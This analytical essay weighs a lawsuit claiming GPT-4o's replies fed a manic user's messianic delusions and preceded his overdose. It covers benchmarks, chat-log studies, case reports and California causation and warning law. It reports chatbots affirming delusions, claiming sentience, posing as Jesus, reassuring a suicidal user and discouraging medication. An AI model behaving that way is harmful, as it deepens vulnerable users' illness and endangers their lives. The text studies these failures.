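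The researchers ran the scripts on eight models and had another model, GPT-4o mini, score each reply from 0 (challenging the delusion) to 2 (agreeing with it or adding to it). GPT-4o averaged 1.08. GPT-5, which OpenAI released a little over four months after Lines's overdose, averaged 0.42, and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 did best with 0.26. GPT-4o suggested professional or social support at an average of 1.75 of the six points where the researchers looked for it, compared with 3.75 for GPT-5 and 4.56 for Claude.

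GPT-4o did badly, but not unusually so for its time. Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash scored worse on every measure, averaging 1.34 for agreement with delusions.

The models also confirmed grandiose and messianic delusions more than romantic ones or paranoid-style ones about hidden messages, and they did worse when the user only hinted. Both results fit Lines's case closely. He said openly that he believed he was the son of man, but his messages about death contained many hints, such as his request to leave "this timeline".

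The test has obvious weaknesses. It used only sixteen scripts, and GPT-4o mini, which marked the replies, is closely related to one of the models tested. The scripts are also fixed, so the invented user becomes more deluded by the tenth message even if the model has spent its first nine replies urging a visit to the doctor. The test therefore can't measure whether a chatbot makes anyone worse. Sam Paech's Spiral-Bench, which also uses simulated conversations, scores nine kinds of behaviour, and Moore and colleagues report that every model in it reinforced delusions. They suspect that it is hard to simulate the long and very personal conversations that real users have.

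### Tests with real conversations

In *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs*, Moore, Anthis and colleagues (2026) collected the chats of 19 people who said, or whose families said, that they had suffered psychological harm. The logs contained 391,562 messages, and 81% of the conversations were with GPT-4o. The researchers had a language model label every message and checked 560 of its labels against their own. The model's label matched the majority human label about 78% of the time.

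More than 70% of the chatbots' messages were sycophantic. In 37.5% the chatbot attributed grand significance to the user or the user's ideas, and in 21.2% it falsely presented itself as sentient. Users expressed thoughts of suicide or self-harm in 69 messages. The chatbot discouraged self-harm or pointed to outside help in 56.4% of those cases, but in 9.9% it encouraged or facilitated self-harm.

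GPT-4o's alleged replies to Lines therefore resemble what it told other people, which makes his account more believable and will make it harder for OpenAI to present the replies as an isolated incident. But the researchers looked for people whom chatbots had harmed, found many of them through a support group, and had no comparison group of ordinary users. Their percentages can't be used to estimate how often GPT-4o reinforced delusions in general, or to determine whether another model would have done better with the same people.

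*DelusionEval* addresses the second question. Moore and colleagues selected 589 conversation excerpts, usually about 20 messages long, from 18 users in the same collection. After each user message, they had a different model write the next reply. They left that reply out of the conversation and continued with the original transcript, so every model faced identical messages. GPT-5.1 judged the replies.

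| Source of the replies | Endorsed a delusion | Discouraged self-harm | Facilitated self-harm |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4 Turbo (April 2024 version) | 18.5% | 16.6% | 1.0% |
| GPT-4o (November 2024 version) | 36.7% | 30.0% | 3.0% |
| GPT-5.4 (March 2026 version) | 1.2% | 70.0% | 0.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 12.3% | 47.4% | 0.0% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 32.1% | 37.4% | 0.0% |
| Grok 4.20 | 62.3% | 37.4% | 7.0% |
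| The original chatbots | 85.4% | 28.0% | 7.0% |

Each column covers only conversations that the researchers chose as examples of that behaviour, so the figures are useful for comparing models but not for estimating how they behave in ordinary chats.

GPT-4o endorsed delusions about twice as often as GPT-4 Turbo, an older OpenAI model, and about thirty times as often as GPT-5.4. GPT-5.4 almost never agreed with a delusion, even though it was continuing conversations in which another chatbot, most often GPT-4o, had already agreed many times. This weakens the argument that earlier agreement in a conversation forces a model to keep agreeing.

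When the researchers replayed these conversations to GPT-4o, it endorsed delusions much less often than the original chatbots had. Much of that gap arose because the researchers had picked stretches where the original replies were bad. They suggest that some of it may also come from Memory, ChatGPT's hidden instructions or differences between versions, none of which they could reproduce. If so, the test understates how often GPT-4o endorsed delusions inside ChatGPT. The test also used the November 2024 version, so it doesn't directly measure either of the versions Lines probably used in March.

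OpenAI will have some difficulty dismissing the study as partisan, since it helped to fund it through a grant programme.

### Why 27% does not mean that GPT-4o failed 73% of the time

The lawyers' 27% figure is poor evidence compared with these tests. The lawyers infer from it that GPT-4o was probably failing in about 73% of critical conversations.

The figure comes from OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) and describes a version of GPT-5. OpenAI tested two versions of GPT-5 on more than 1,000 difficult conversations. The version of 15 August 2025 scored 27%, and an improved version of 3 October scored 92%. An automated grader gave those scores, not the expert evaluators whom the lawyers credit.

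OpenAI also built the test around cases where its existing models were not yet giving ideal answers, according to its *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025), which warns that the error rates don't represent normal use. On a separate test about suicide and self-harm, the same August version of GPT-5 scored 77%.

GPT-4o might still have failed. It did worse than GPT-5 on Psychosis-bench, and it might have scored below 27% on OpenAI's test too.

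The lawyers could have used another result from the same post, which does concern GPT-4o. Clinicians compared replies from GPT-4o and the October version of GPT-5, and found that GPT-5 gave 39% fewer undesirable replies in hard conversations about mental health and 52% fewer in those about suicide and self-harm. These are substantial reductions, but they don't show how often GPT-4o failed. A 39% reduction could be a fall from 50% to about 30%, or from 10% to about 6%. The clinicians also agreed with one another on only 71% to 77% of replies.

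### Was a safer design possible in March 2025?

The lawyers' main evidence that it was possible is the exchange of 30 October 2025, when ChatGPT declined to speak to Lines as God. They attribute the refusal to GPT-4o, but another model could have written it even if Lines had selected GPT-4o. Axios' *OpenAI to safeguard ChatGPT for teens and people in crisis* (2025) reported at the start of September that OpenAI was beginning to send some sensitive conversations to models such as GPT-5-thinking. By 27 October the company said it had re-routed sensitive conversations from other models to safer ones.

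OpenAI's records should show which model refused. If it was GPT-5, the refusal proves little about March, because OpenAI released GPT-5 in August. If it was GPT-4o, the exchange is more useful to Lines, since it would show that the model he blames could decline the role. Even then, he made the request months after his recovery, and the lawyers don't quote the messages around it. Declining a single request is also easier than dropping a role after hours of conversation with a manic user.

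OpenAI's response to the bad April update is better evidence. Late on Sunday 27 April 2025, the company changed GPT-4o's system prompt, the hidden instructions that ChatGPT gives the model in every conversation. OpenAI says it did this to reduce much of the harm quickly while it prepared to restore the older version. The change required no new training, and it came only a month after the overdose. OpenAI could presumably have written an instruction in March telling GPT-4o never to claim to be God or to assure users that they weren't delusional. GPT-4o might not have followed it throughout a long conversation, but an expert could test that if OpenAI still has the March versions.

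The best evidence may be GPT-4 Turbo. It was available before Lines's crisis, so his lawyers could use it without being restricted by section 1151, which limits evidence of later repairs. In *DelusionEval*, it endorsed delusions half as often as GPT-4o. OpenAI therefore already knew how to build a commercial chatbot with less of this tendency when it released GPT-4o.

OpenAI can reasonably reply that GPT-4 Turbo discouraged self-harm in only 16.6% of replies, compared with 30.0% for GPT-4o, so going back to it might have exchanged one danger for another. GPT-4 Turbo also lacked some of the abilities that made GPT-4o attractive. But Lines can argue that OpenAI should have noticed that GPT-4o was more likely to endorse delusions and corrected this before release, without arguing that it should have kept the old model. Doing so would have required the kind of test OpenAI didn't have.

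### Was GPT-4o built to maximise engagement?

The lawyers make a stronger accusation, that "every response was engineered to keep Michael hooked". The public evidence supports a weaker version of it.

OpenAI trained GPT-4o partly to please users. This is a different aim from prolonging conversations, since a user may approve of a quick, correct answer and leave, but the two aims often lead to the same behaviour. OpenAI's list of reward signals doesn't include the time people spend chatting, though the list ends with "and so on", so it isn't complete.

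The way OpenAI chooses which version to release is a more promising lead. It tries each candidate on a small group of users and looks at their ratings, their preferences between replies and their "usage patterns". If those patterns include how long or how often people chat, engagement could have influenced which version of GPT-4o Lines received, even if OpenAI never trained the model to extend conversations. OpenAI's decision in April also fits the lawyers' account. Some of its expert testers felt the new version was slightly off, but the company released it because the users who tried it liked it.

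The chat logs are harder to interpret. In the study of 19 users, Moore and colleagues found that after the user or the chatbot expressed romantic interest, the rest of the conversation was more than twice as long on average. Conversations also tended to last longer after the chatbot claimed to be sentient. Lines's lawyers could cite this to argue that affection and claims of being real kept him talking. But people who are already attached to a chatbot probably both talk to it longer and draw more affection from it, and the researchers accept that causation could run in either direction.

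Lines can win his design claim without proving this motive, which matters mainly for punitive damages. To prove it, his lawyers would need to find out which reward signals OpenAI used for the January and March versions and which usage figures its managers saw before approving them.

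## Did the conversations cause the suicide attempt?

OpenAI can be liable for Lines's overdose only if a defect in GPT-4o's design contributed to it. His lawyers tend not to separate three accusations: that the conversations started his mania, that they deepened or prolonged it, and that they led him to attempt suicide. Lines doesn't have to prove that ChatGPT started the mania. The most natural way to prove that it contributed to the overdose is to show that GPT-4o strengthened the delusion he was acting on.

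### The mania probably began without ChatGPT

By 10 February 2025 Lines was ill enough for an airline to divert a flight, and his lawyers quote no earlier ChatGPT reply that could explain his condition. It is unclear whether he had been manic before his questions turned to scripture. Sarnowski describes Lines's disorder as bipolar I, which would mean he had had at least one manic episode at some point. But his lawyers say only that doctors diagnosed bipolar disorder in 2024, and some forms of it don't involve full mania.

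The length of the episode doesn't point to ChatGPT either. Untreated mania often lasts about three months, and treatment usually shortens it. If Lines's episode began around the time of the flight and ended in late May, it lasted nearly four months, which is long but not extraordinary. Religious delusions are also common in mania, whether or not the person uses a chatbot.

OpenAI can add that roughly a third of people with bipolar disorder attempt suicide at some point in their lives. The illness can therefore lead to an attempt without a chatbot's involvement, but the figure covers decades and doesn't make an attempt likely on any particular night. Most attempts happen during depression or mixed episodes, which combine the energy of mania with despair, and they are much less common during elated mania. Tech Justice Law and its co-counsel write in the complaint that Lines had no suicidal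 thoughts before March 2025. If his medical records confirm this, his illness explains the attempt less fully, although he had been diagnosed only the year before.

### What psychiatrists have reported

*First Episode Mania with Delusions of Grandeur and Reference*, a preprint by Østergaard (2026), describes the case that comes closest to showing that a chatbot can start mania. A man in his twenties began using ChatGPT intensively for his master's thesis, then for advice about himself. Over eight weeks he became severely manic. He believed he belonged to an international resistance movement and had found a way to predict the stock market that would protect Europe from American tariffs. ChatGPT consistently reinforced these beliefs. He had no personal or family history of mental illness and no history of drug use. Seven months after leaving hospital, he was well and working full time.

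Because this person had no earlier illness, ChatGPT looks more important here than in Lines's case. But many people have their first manic episode in their twenties, so some will have it while writing a thesis with ChatGPT, and a single case can't rule out coincidence.

A London patient's experience was much more like Lines's. *Substance-induced manic psychosis in which delusions were corroborated by a chatbot* (Shah and Morrin, 2026) describes a man in his thirties who took several drugs at a party-like event, slept about five hours in six nights and believed he was having a spiritual awakening. GPT-4o told him that his brain was "finally unboxed" and played down the possibility of mania, even after he had gone to hospital. It also discouraged him from taking an antipsychotic. He refused the drug, citing a chatbot's advice, but accepted it after doctors detained him.

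Shah and Morrin think the drugs were the more likely cause and call any contribution from the chatbot speculative. Still, a chatbot that discourages a patient from following his treatment can prolong an episode it didn't start. Lines's lawyers don't allege that GPT-4o discouraged him from following his treatment before the overdose.

Hospital records cover far more people, but in much less detail. In central Denmark, Østergaard and two colleagues searched the notes of 53,974 psychiatric patients for mentions of chatbots between September 2022 and June 2025. They judged that a chatbot might have harmed 38 patients. Eleven of those cases mainly involved delusions, six involved suicidal thoughts or self-harm, and fewer than five involved mania. Another 32 patients seemed to use chatbots constructively, for example to relieve loneliness. In Aarhus University's *New research*, Østergaard called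 the harmful cases "the tip of the iceberg", because the researchers could find only those that staff had written down. The researchers also emphasised that they had not shown a direct causal relationship.

Researchers at Vanderbilt University Medical Center in Tennessee found 28 cases of what they called AI psychosis among 215,712 patients who received mental health care between December 2022 and April 2026, according to Psychiatric News' *AI Psychosis More Common in Patients in Their First Episode* (2026). Three raters read the notes and judged the chatbot's role, according to the abstract of *Characterizing artificial intelligence (AI) psychosis in a large academic medical setting*. They classed it as an amplifier, which worsened existing symptoms, in 64% of the cases and rarely as a catalyst, which brought on new ones.

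The Vanderbilt result fits the modest version of Lines's claim, that he was already manic and GPT-4o made him worse. But the raters were interpreting clinicians' notes with an unvalidated scale, so "amplifier" is an informed opinion about cause rather than a measurement. The researchers also noted that 24 of the 28 cases came after GPT-4o's release. That count is less striking because more than half of the study period also came after the release, and many more people were using chatbots by then.

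John Torous, a Harvard psychiatrist, expected a wave of patients after reading about AI psychosis in the news, but it never came, according to Harvard Gazette's *What to make of AI psychosis* (2026). The Vanderbilt figures also suggest that such cases are rare, or at least that doctors rarely record them. Rarity matters when a jury weighs GPT-4o's risks against its benefits, but Lines could still be one of the rare cases.

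A randomised trial would be better evidence, because chance would decide who talked to which chatbot. *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Extended Chatbot Use* (2025), by researchers from OpenAI and MIT, reports a four-week trial with 981 people. But it measured outcomes such as loneliness, emotional dependence and problematic use, not mania or delusions. No ethics committee would let researchers assign manic patients to a chatbot that affirms their delusions, so nobody is likely to run a trial that would answer Lines's question directly.

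The literature review *The Parallel Consultation* concludes that existing research can suggest how a chatbot might worsen psychosis but can't establish that it does. A jury, though, only has to decide what is more likely than not in one man's case, and it can read his chats. The immediate danger for Lines is that a California judge can exclude speculative expert testimony. A list of similar patients won't be enough, so his experts will need to explain why they blame GPT-4o for part of what happened to him.

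### Did the mania cause the chatting?

People in a manic state sleep less, talk more and pursue grand ideas, which could keep someone up half the night typing to a chatbot. OpenAI can therefore agree that Lines's use increased sharply as his delusions grew, but argue that his lawyers have confused cause and effect.

Some of the case reports support this explanation. *Chatbots, delusions, and treatment failure* (Palaniyappan and Krishnadas, 2026) describes a 19-year-old who already believed he was receiving coded messages about a "mission" when doctors diagnosed psychosis. He started spending most evenings with a chatbot only later. *You're Not Crazy* (Pierre, Gaeta and colleagues, 2025) describes a 26-year-old woman with no earlier psychosis or mania, which seems more favorable to Lines. But she had lost sleep before she asked a chatbot to help her reach her dead brother, according to *Psychiatrists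 hope chat logs can reveal the secrets of AI psychosis* (López González).

Lines's lawyers say his conversations with GPT-4o made him lose sleep and cut him off from friends and family. Sleep loss and isolation are also familiar signs of a developing bipolar episode. *It Is the Journey, Not the Destination*, an article about chatbot safety, lists compulsive use, disrupted sleep and withdrawal as possible harms but adds that they may come before a serious breakdown.

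The two explanations are compatible. Mania could have kept Lines awake and talking to GPT-4o, and the lost sleep could then have worsened the mania. In that case ChatGPT would have contributed to his decline even though his illness came first. But an absorbing video game could have kept him awake too. To blame GPT-4o's sycophancy in particular, Lines has to show that the content of the replies contributed to his decline.

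### From a promise to an overdose

The best evidence that what the chatbot wrote mattered is GPT-4o's promise on 22 March that Jesus would appear. When nobody came, Lines asked to die. His lawyers write that before the overdose he was again agitated because Jesus had not come. Mania can make a man believe he is the Messiah, but in the quoted chats the promise came from GPT-4o. If the disappointment contributed to his despair, the chatbot had added something that his illness alone might not have produced.

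GPT-4o's reply about the people close to him may have mattered even more. Many suicidal people hold back because they don't want to hurt those they love. Lines seems to have been thinking about this when he asked GPT-4o to make his friends and family not miss him, and its reassurance could have removed one of his remaining reasons to stay alive.

OpenAI has a serious argument that Lines might have attempted suicide without GPT-4o. Shortly before the overdose he wrote that he was "just suffering", which sounds like a mixed episode, and people in mixed episodes attempt suicide without any encouragement. The missing messages might also reveal another reason for his despair, such as the consequences of the flight or a quarrel with someone he loved. Even so, if the excerpts are representative, GPT-4o probably contributed to the attempt, though they don't show that he would have been safe without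 it.

### How much of a cause does the law require?

In California law, a substantial factor is one that a reasonable person would consider to have contributed to the harm. It needn't be the only cause or the main one. But conduct usually doesn't count as a substantial factor if the same harm would have happened without it.

So a jury could decide that bipolar disorder was the main cause of the overdose and still find for Lines, if it thought he would not have taken the overdose without GPT-4o's replies. If it thought he would have taken it that night anyway, it would have to find for OpenAI, however bad the replies were.

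His vulnerability is not in itself a defence. A defendant is liable even if the injured person was unusually vulnerable, so a careless driver who breaks the leg of a man with brittle bones must pay for the broken leg, even if the collision would only have bruised someone else. Similarly, OpenAI can't escape liability by showing that a healthy user would have dismissed a message claiming to be from Jesus.

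Lines can recover damages only for whatever GPT-4o added to his illness, not for the illness itself. His time on a breathing tube would clearly count if he proved that GPT-4o contributed to the overdose. The weeks of mania are harder, because he would have spent some of them manic anyway. A jury would have to estimate how much of the mania GPT-4o added, using his medical history and the experts' evidence.

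### When suicide breaks the chain

American courts traditionally treated suicide as a free choice for which no one else was responsible. The California Court of Appeal changed that rule in 1960 in *Tate v. Canonica*. Justin Tate had killed himself after the defendants allegedly threatened and humiliated him, and his widow and children sued. The defendants argued that suicide always breaks the chain of causation. Judge Duniway disagreed and set out different rules for intentional and negligent wrongs.

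A defendant who meant to cause serious distress is liable for a suicide if the distress was a substantial factor in it, even if the victim knew what he was doing. Lines can't easily use this rule, because he doesn't allege in any of his seven claims that OpenAI meant to distress him.

In a negligence case, a suicide breaks the chain of causation if the person understood the act and could have refrained from it. It doesn't break the chain if the defendant's negligence caused a mental illness that produced an "uncontrollable impulse". Duniway rejected a rule that would have released the defendant merely because the person knew what he was doing. The California Court of Appeal added in *Grant v. F. P. Lathrop Constr. Co.* (1978) that a condition producing such an impulse is surely an "unsound and deranged condition of the mind".

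The negligence rule helps Lines in some ways. He was manic and believed that Jesus was speaking to him. His request to come back from outside "this timeline" may help OpenAI excuse GPT-4o's reply, but it also suggests that he didn't understand that death would be permanent. That would be evidence that he wasn't making a free and rational choice.

Lines's existing illness is a bigger problem for him under *Tate* than under the ordinary rule about vulnerable victims, because Duniway was writing about negligence that *causes* a mental illness. OpenAI can say that Lines already had bipolar disorder. Lines can reply that making his mania severe enough to take away his self-control should also count, and that it would be odd for the law to protect a healthy person driven to suicide but not a sick one. Even so, he may have to prove that GPT-4o worsened his mania, not just that its replies encouraged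 the overdose.

Lines's complaint also has a gap. Duniway held that the Tate family's complaint was inadequate, partly because it didn't state whether Tate had acted under an uncontrollable impulse. In the product and negligence claims, Lines's lawyers call GPT-4o a "substantial factor" but don't allege such an impulse either. Elsewhere they refer to "Michael's decision to take his own life", which OpenAI could quote in a demurrer. The gap should be easy to fix, because the appeal court gave the Tates a chance to amend and Lines would probably get one too.

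He may not need to prove an uncontrollable impulse. Duniway left open whether a defendant could be liable for a voluntary suicide that was reasonably foreseeable. In a later California appeal, summarised by the law firm Horvitz & Levy, a mother sued a facility, Lighthouse, over her son's suicide. Lighthouse wanted the jury to consider whether his act had broken the chain of causation between its negligence and his death. The appeal court said an intentional suicide can break that chain if it wasn't reasonably foreseeable, but held that the jury had already found this one foreseeable when it found Lighthouse negligent.

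That approach would help Lines a great deal, because six days earlier he had told GPT-4o to let him die. OpenAI would answer that a chatbot company isn't responsible for its users the way a facility is for its residents. *Tate* partly supports that answer, since Duniway treated hospitals and asylums as special cases. It is also unclear how Duniway's distinction between intentional and negligent wrongs applies to strict liability, which requires neither intent nor negligence. A judge would probably still ask whether the overdose was too independent of the defect.

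### The pastors who counselled Kenneth Nally

OpenAI can also cite the Supreme Court of California's decision in *Nally v. Grace Community Church* (1988). Kenneth Nally, a 24-year-old member of a Protestant church, died by suicide after receiving counselling from its pastors. Eleven days before his death, he asked one of them whether Christians who kill themselves are still saved. The pastor said that a person once saved is always saved, but that it would be wrong to think in such terms. Nally's parents sued the church and lost.

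Most of the judgment concerns whether the pastors had a duty to send Nally to a psychiatrist, but Chief Justice Lucas also called the connection between their conduct and his death "tenuous at best". Five physicians and a psychiatrist had examined him in his last weeks, and the pastors had arranged or encouraged many of those visits. Nally's parents had turned down proposals to put him in a psychiatric hospital.

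Lines has much stronger evidence of causation than Nally's parents did. In the quoted replies from March, GPT-4o never refers him to a doctor, and its last messages came on the night of the overdose. He also has the messages themselves. Nally's parents wanted to play the jury a tape of a pastor answering a student's question 18 months after their son's death, but the judge excluded it, partly because it couldn't show what the pastor had told Nally. *Nally* would help OpenAI more if Lines's medical records showed that doctors had seen him repeatedly between the flight and the overdose and could not help him.

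### Dividing the blame

California reduces a plaintiff's damages by his own share of the fault, in both negligence and strict liability cases. In the Lighthouse case, the jury put 65% of the blame on the facility and 35% on the man who died. If a jury divided the blame the same way in Lines's case and valued his losses at $1 million, he would receive $650,000.

It would be hard to blame Lines for the overdose itself if he couldn't control what he was doing. Duniway wrote that it would be "anomalous" to find a victim negligent for an involuntary act that the defendant had caused. OpenAI would do better to focus on choices Lines made while he was well. For example, a jury could assign him some of the fault if he had stopped taking his medication in January against medical advice, though there is no public evidence that he did.

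The jury could also blame people who aren't defendants, such as a doctor who carelessly discharged him after the plane landed in Denver. OpenAI would then pay only its own share of the damages for pain and suffering.

### What if GPT-4o had urged him to get help?

Lines needs to prove what difference it would have made if ChatGPT had refused to speak as Jesus and had urged him to see a doctor. Comparing what happened with a world in which he had never used a chatbot would be the wrong test.

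The best opportunity was on 1 March, when he still suspected that he was deluded. According to the complaint, he had been getting regular treatment, so he presumably had a doctor to call, and the doctor would have had four weeks to help him. But people in a manic state often reject advice. The London patient wrote afterwards that he had ignored his family, friends and doctors but had come to depend on the chatbot's feedback, so he might have listened if the same advice had come from ChatGPT. Later, when he had recovered enough to appreciate the answer, he put the same prompt to another model, and it suggested that he speak to a healthcare professional.

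A refusal might also have sent Lines looking for agreement elsewhere. He told GPT-4o that other people had corroborated his belief, and he could easily have opened a different chatbot. Even then, GPT-4o would not have promised him a visit from Jesus, and he would have had at least one source telling him he might be ill.

By the evening of 28 March, the chances of preventing an attempt were worse. Suicidal crises often pass within hours, so ChatGPT could have prevented the overdose by asking Lines plainly what he meant and then giving him the number of a crisis line. Ending the conversation could have helped or harmed him. It would have stopped ChatGPT from encouraging him, but he thought he was talking to Jesus and might have felt abandoned again.

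If Lines had already taken the overdose when he wrote "I took enough", GPT-4o's reply can't have caused the attempt. It could still have made his injuries worse, because several hours passed before the medical team found him. If GPT-4o had persuaded him to call an ambulance, he might have avoided the breathing tube and some of the nerve damage. Kenneth Nally temporarily lost the use of an arm after lying on it while unconscious from an earlier overdose, so the delay could plausibly have caused Lines's drop foot. A toxicologist could estimate how much an earlier call would have helped.

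For each of these possibilities, Lines has to show that a better reply would *probably* have made a difference. A one-in-three chance that he would have called his doctor wouldn't be enough. He will therefore find it easier to argue about the whole of March than about any single message, since a month of cautious replies would have given him many chances to get help. That argument also fits his claim that the defect was GPT-4o's general tendency to agree.

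### The evidence that could answer the question

| Evidence | What it could show |
| --- | --- |
| Complete chat logs with timestamps | Whether all-night conversations came before the signs of mania or after them, and whether Lines or GPT-4o first suggested that Jesus would appear |
| Psychiatric records from 2024 | Whether he had already been manic, and whether he had had religious delusions or thoughts of suicide |
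| Records from Denver in February 2025 | How ill he was, and whether anyone treated him |
| Prescription records | Whether he stopped or changed his medication before the flight or the overdose |
| Data from his phone or a fitness tracker | How much he slept on nights with and without ChatGPT |
| Hospital notes from March and April 2025 | What he told doctors about his reasons for the overdose |

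If the chat logs show that Lines's messages became rapid and disjointed before GPT-4o said anything unusual, that would suggest that the illness was driving the conversation. If they show that he repeatedly calmed down or expressed doubt, and became more certain after each reassuring reply, they would support his account. But the logs may be the easiest of these records to misread, because they don't record whether he slept or talked to other people between messages.

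His state of mind on 30 October 2025, when ChatGPT declined to speak to him as God, could also be informative. He says he is not religious outside his manic episodes, so the request may have been a sign that he was becoming manic again. If he was, and the refusal led him to seek help, the exchange would be the closest thing to a test of what a different reply could have done in March. If he was well and only checking how ChatGPT would respond, it would provide almost no evidence about causation.

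The hospital notes are probably the most valuable evidence, because doctors wrote them before anyone was planning a lawsuit. If Lines told the doctors that Jesus had told him through ChatGPT to come home, the notes would be strong evidence for him, even though he was still delusional then. They would help OpenAI nearly as much if he blamed something else and never mentioned ChatGPT.

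## What a company owes users it knows to be at risk

Two of Lines's claims accuse OpenAI of failing to warn him, one under strict liability and the other under negligence. For these he has to show that the company knew or could have known of a danger, that it didn't adequately warn him, and that an adequate warning would probably have prevented the harm. He doesn't have to prove that OpenAI should have designed GPT-4o differently. Elsewhere in the complaint, Tech Justice Law and its co-counsel argue for a much heavier duty. They say OpenAI should have used what Lines told ChatGPT about his illness to recognise the crisis and intervene.

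### Known and knowable dangers

California's rule on warnings comes from the state Supreme Court's decision in *Anderson v. Owens-Corning Fiberglas Corp* (1991). Carl Anderson, an electrician, worked near asbestos insulation at a naval shipyard between 1941 and 1976, and said the asbestos gave him lung disease. The manufacturers wanted to tell the jury that nobody could have known of the danger at the time. Justice Panelli held that they could, because a company can't warn people about an unknowable danger.

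Under strict liability, a manufacturer must warn of any risk it could have discovered from the "generally recognized and prevailing best scientific and medical knowledge" available when it distributed the product. This applies even if it had a sensible reason for not warning. Panelli gave the example of a company whose own tests contradict other scientists' findings. That company might defeat a negligence claim but would still be strictly liable. Justice Mosk, who dissented in part, thought the distinction often made little difference, since both claims depend on what the manufacturer knew or should have known.

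Under the rule, Lines can't use most of the research into chatbots and delusions to show what was knowable, because that research was published after his overdose. OpenAI also can't excuse itself by saying it had no test for sycophancy. Nor could it defeat the strict liability claim by pointing out that its competitors gave no warnings either.

By March 2025, psychiatrists had long known that mania can cause religious delusions, and AI researchers had been publishing work on sycophancy for more than a year. In 2023 Østergaard, the Danish psychiatrist who later described the student with mania, had suggested in an editorial that chatbots might fuel delusions in people prone to psychosis. OpenAI can reply that an editorial offers a hypothesis, not prevailing medical knowledge. But it was easy to foresee that a program that tends to agree with people might reinforce the delusions of someone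 who thinks he is the Messiah, so Lines probably has the stronger argument.

The way OpenAI distributes ChatGPT also helps Lines's case. OpenAI supplied GPT-4o each time he opened the app, so it could have shown him a new warning on any day before the overdose. A carmaker, by contrast, sells a car once and may struggle to find the owner later.

### Is bipolar disorder like an allergy?

OpenAI may argue that GPT-4o was safe for nearly everyone and that the company didn't have to warn the public about a danger to a few people. California's courts have considered this question in allergy cases.

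In the California Court of Appeal's *Livingston v. Marie Callenders, Inc* (1999), David Livingston told a waitress that he had asthma and asked whether the vegetable soup contained the flavouring MSG. By his account, she assured him that it didn't. It did, and he said that the reaction stopped his heart and damaged his brain. The trial judge threw out his strict liability claim because there was nothing wrong with the soup. The appeal court disagreed, holding that a seller may have to warn of an ingredient if:

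- a substantial number of people are allergic to it;
- its danger is not generally known, or consumers would not reasonably expect to find it in the product; and
- the seller knew, or should have known, of both the ingredient and the danger.

Sellers needn't warn about common allergies, such as those to eggs or strawberries, because people who have them usually know. The court gave Livingston a new trial on the claim that the restaurant should have warned about MSG, even though a jury had already found that the restaurant wasn't negligent. But it emphasised that it was not declaring a duty to give diners such a warning.

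The comparison with an allergy could hurt Lines under the consumer-expectations test, but it helps him here. He knew he had bipolar disorder, as people know they are allergic to eggs, but he had no reason to expect that a chatbot might tell a manic user that his delusion was a divine calling. GPT-4o's tendency to agree was like an ingredient missing from the label. OpenAI could argue that anyone who used the model could see how agreeable it was, but a user who notices that a chatbot flatters his business plan does not necessarily foresee what it will do when he is ill.

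It is harder to decide whether enough people are susceptible. The lawyers' figure of 3% of American adults includes everyone with bipolar disorder, whereas the allergy rule counts only people who react to the particular ingredient. Nobody knows how many people with the disorder would become more deluded by talking to GPT-4o, and doctors have recorded few such cases. The appeal court set no minimum and left the question to juries. The severity of the harm should count in Lines's favour, because *Anderson* requires a warning when a risk, including one of death or major disability, is serious enough to call for a real choice by the user.

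### When would a warning have worked?

Livingston's case on causation was simple because he would not have eaten the soup if he had known what was in it. But Lines used ChatGPT for 19 months before the overdose, so the effect of a warning would have depended on when he saw it.

A warning on 28 March would probably have come too late. By then he believed that Jesus was speaking to him, and people in that state can fit almost anything into the delusion, including a notice that they are talking to a machine. A warning on 1 March or 22 March, while he was still voicing doubts, would have had a better chance of working.

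The best time to warn him was the autumn of 2024, when he told ChatGPT about his diagnosis. According to the complaint, he had responded to the diagnosis by reading clinical literature and committing to regular treatment. He might well have taken notice of a message that ChatGPT can agree with false beliefs, that this is especially risky during mania, and that he should tell his doctor or a relative if he began sleeping less and using ChatGPT more. OpenAI could have shown him the message once, without monitoring him afterwards. The warning might still have failed, because someone who read it while well in October may have forgotten it by March.

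The lawyers also say warnings would have led Lines's family and friends to discourage or monitor his use. But OpenAI had no way to contact them, and they didn't know how dependent on ChatGPT he had become. They might have seen a public warning without connecting it to him. It would have been more practical to advise Lines himself to tell someone.

The content of a warning also matters. The plaintiff's lawyers list dangers they say OpenAI should have disclosed, including psychological dependency, harmful content, the limits of its safety features and "special dangers to vulnerable users". That last phrase would be useless as a warning because readers wouldn't know whether it applied to them or what to look out for. Panelli observed in *Anderson* that if any warning were enough to prevent liability, manufacturers could protect themselves with very broad ones that helped nobody.

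### What OpenAI knew, and what its software stored

The lawyers allege that OpenAI had "actual knowledge" of the danger because of its moderation systems, its user data and its safety team's warnings. They also cite Altman's remark that people use ChatGPT as a therapist and that "we haven't figured that out yet". Altman said this on a podcast in July 2025, four months after the overdose. He was discussing whether conversations with ChatGPT should be legally confidential, so the remark is poor evidence that he knew GPT-4o was dangerous.

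A *New York Times* investigation from November 2025 offers a better lead. The lawyers cite it to support their claim that OpenAI had not studied users' emotional attachment until that spring, but it also reported that in March 2025 Altman and other leaders received a wave of puzzling emails from people who had been having extraordinary conversations with ChatGPT, and that Altman asked colleagues to look into it. If some of those emails arrived before 28 March, they could show that OpenAI's managers had heard about users like Lines while he was still talking to GPT-4o.

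That would be knowledge about users in general, which is all a duty to warn requires. MSG would have been just as dangerous to Livingston if he had never mentioned his asthma. A duty to intervene in Lines's conversations would require OpenAI to know something about him in particular. To show that it did, the lawyers write that OpenAI's monitoring systems "documented Michael's disability and deteriorating mental state".

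A company generally knows what its employees learn in the course of their work, but storing a message doesn't mean that any employee has read it. If storing a message counted as knowing what it said, OpenAI would know everything that hundreds of millions of people had ever typed into ChatGPT, including jokes, lies and fiction. OpenAI could also escape the duty by deleting every diagnosis, which would be good for privacy but would leave ChatGPT less able to respond carefully.

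But a user's messages can count toward what OpenAI knows even if no employee has read them. Suppose a pharmacy's computer holds a record of a customer's allergy to a drug, and the pharmacy sells her that drug because nobody programmed the computer to raise an alert. Few people would accept the excuse that no pharmacist had looked at the record. The comparison isn't perfect, since pharmacies ask about allergies for safety reasons, while Lines volunteered his diagnosis to a general-purpose chatbot. It is much closer if OpenAI's moderation software gave his messages a high risk score and the company had set up no response to such scores.

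A federal court in Florida, hearing the lawsuit over the Florida State University shooting, may address first whether a company "knows" what a user has told its chatbot. A ruling there would not bind California's judges, but they would probably read it closely.

### How many users are at risk?

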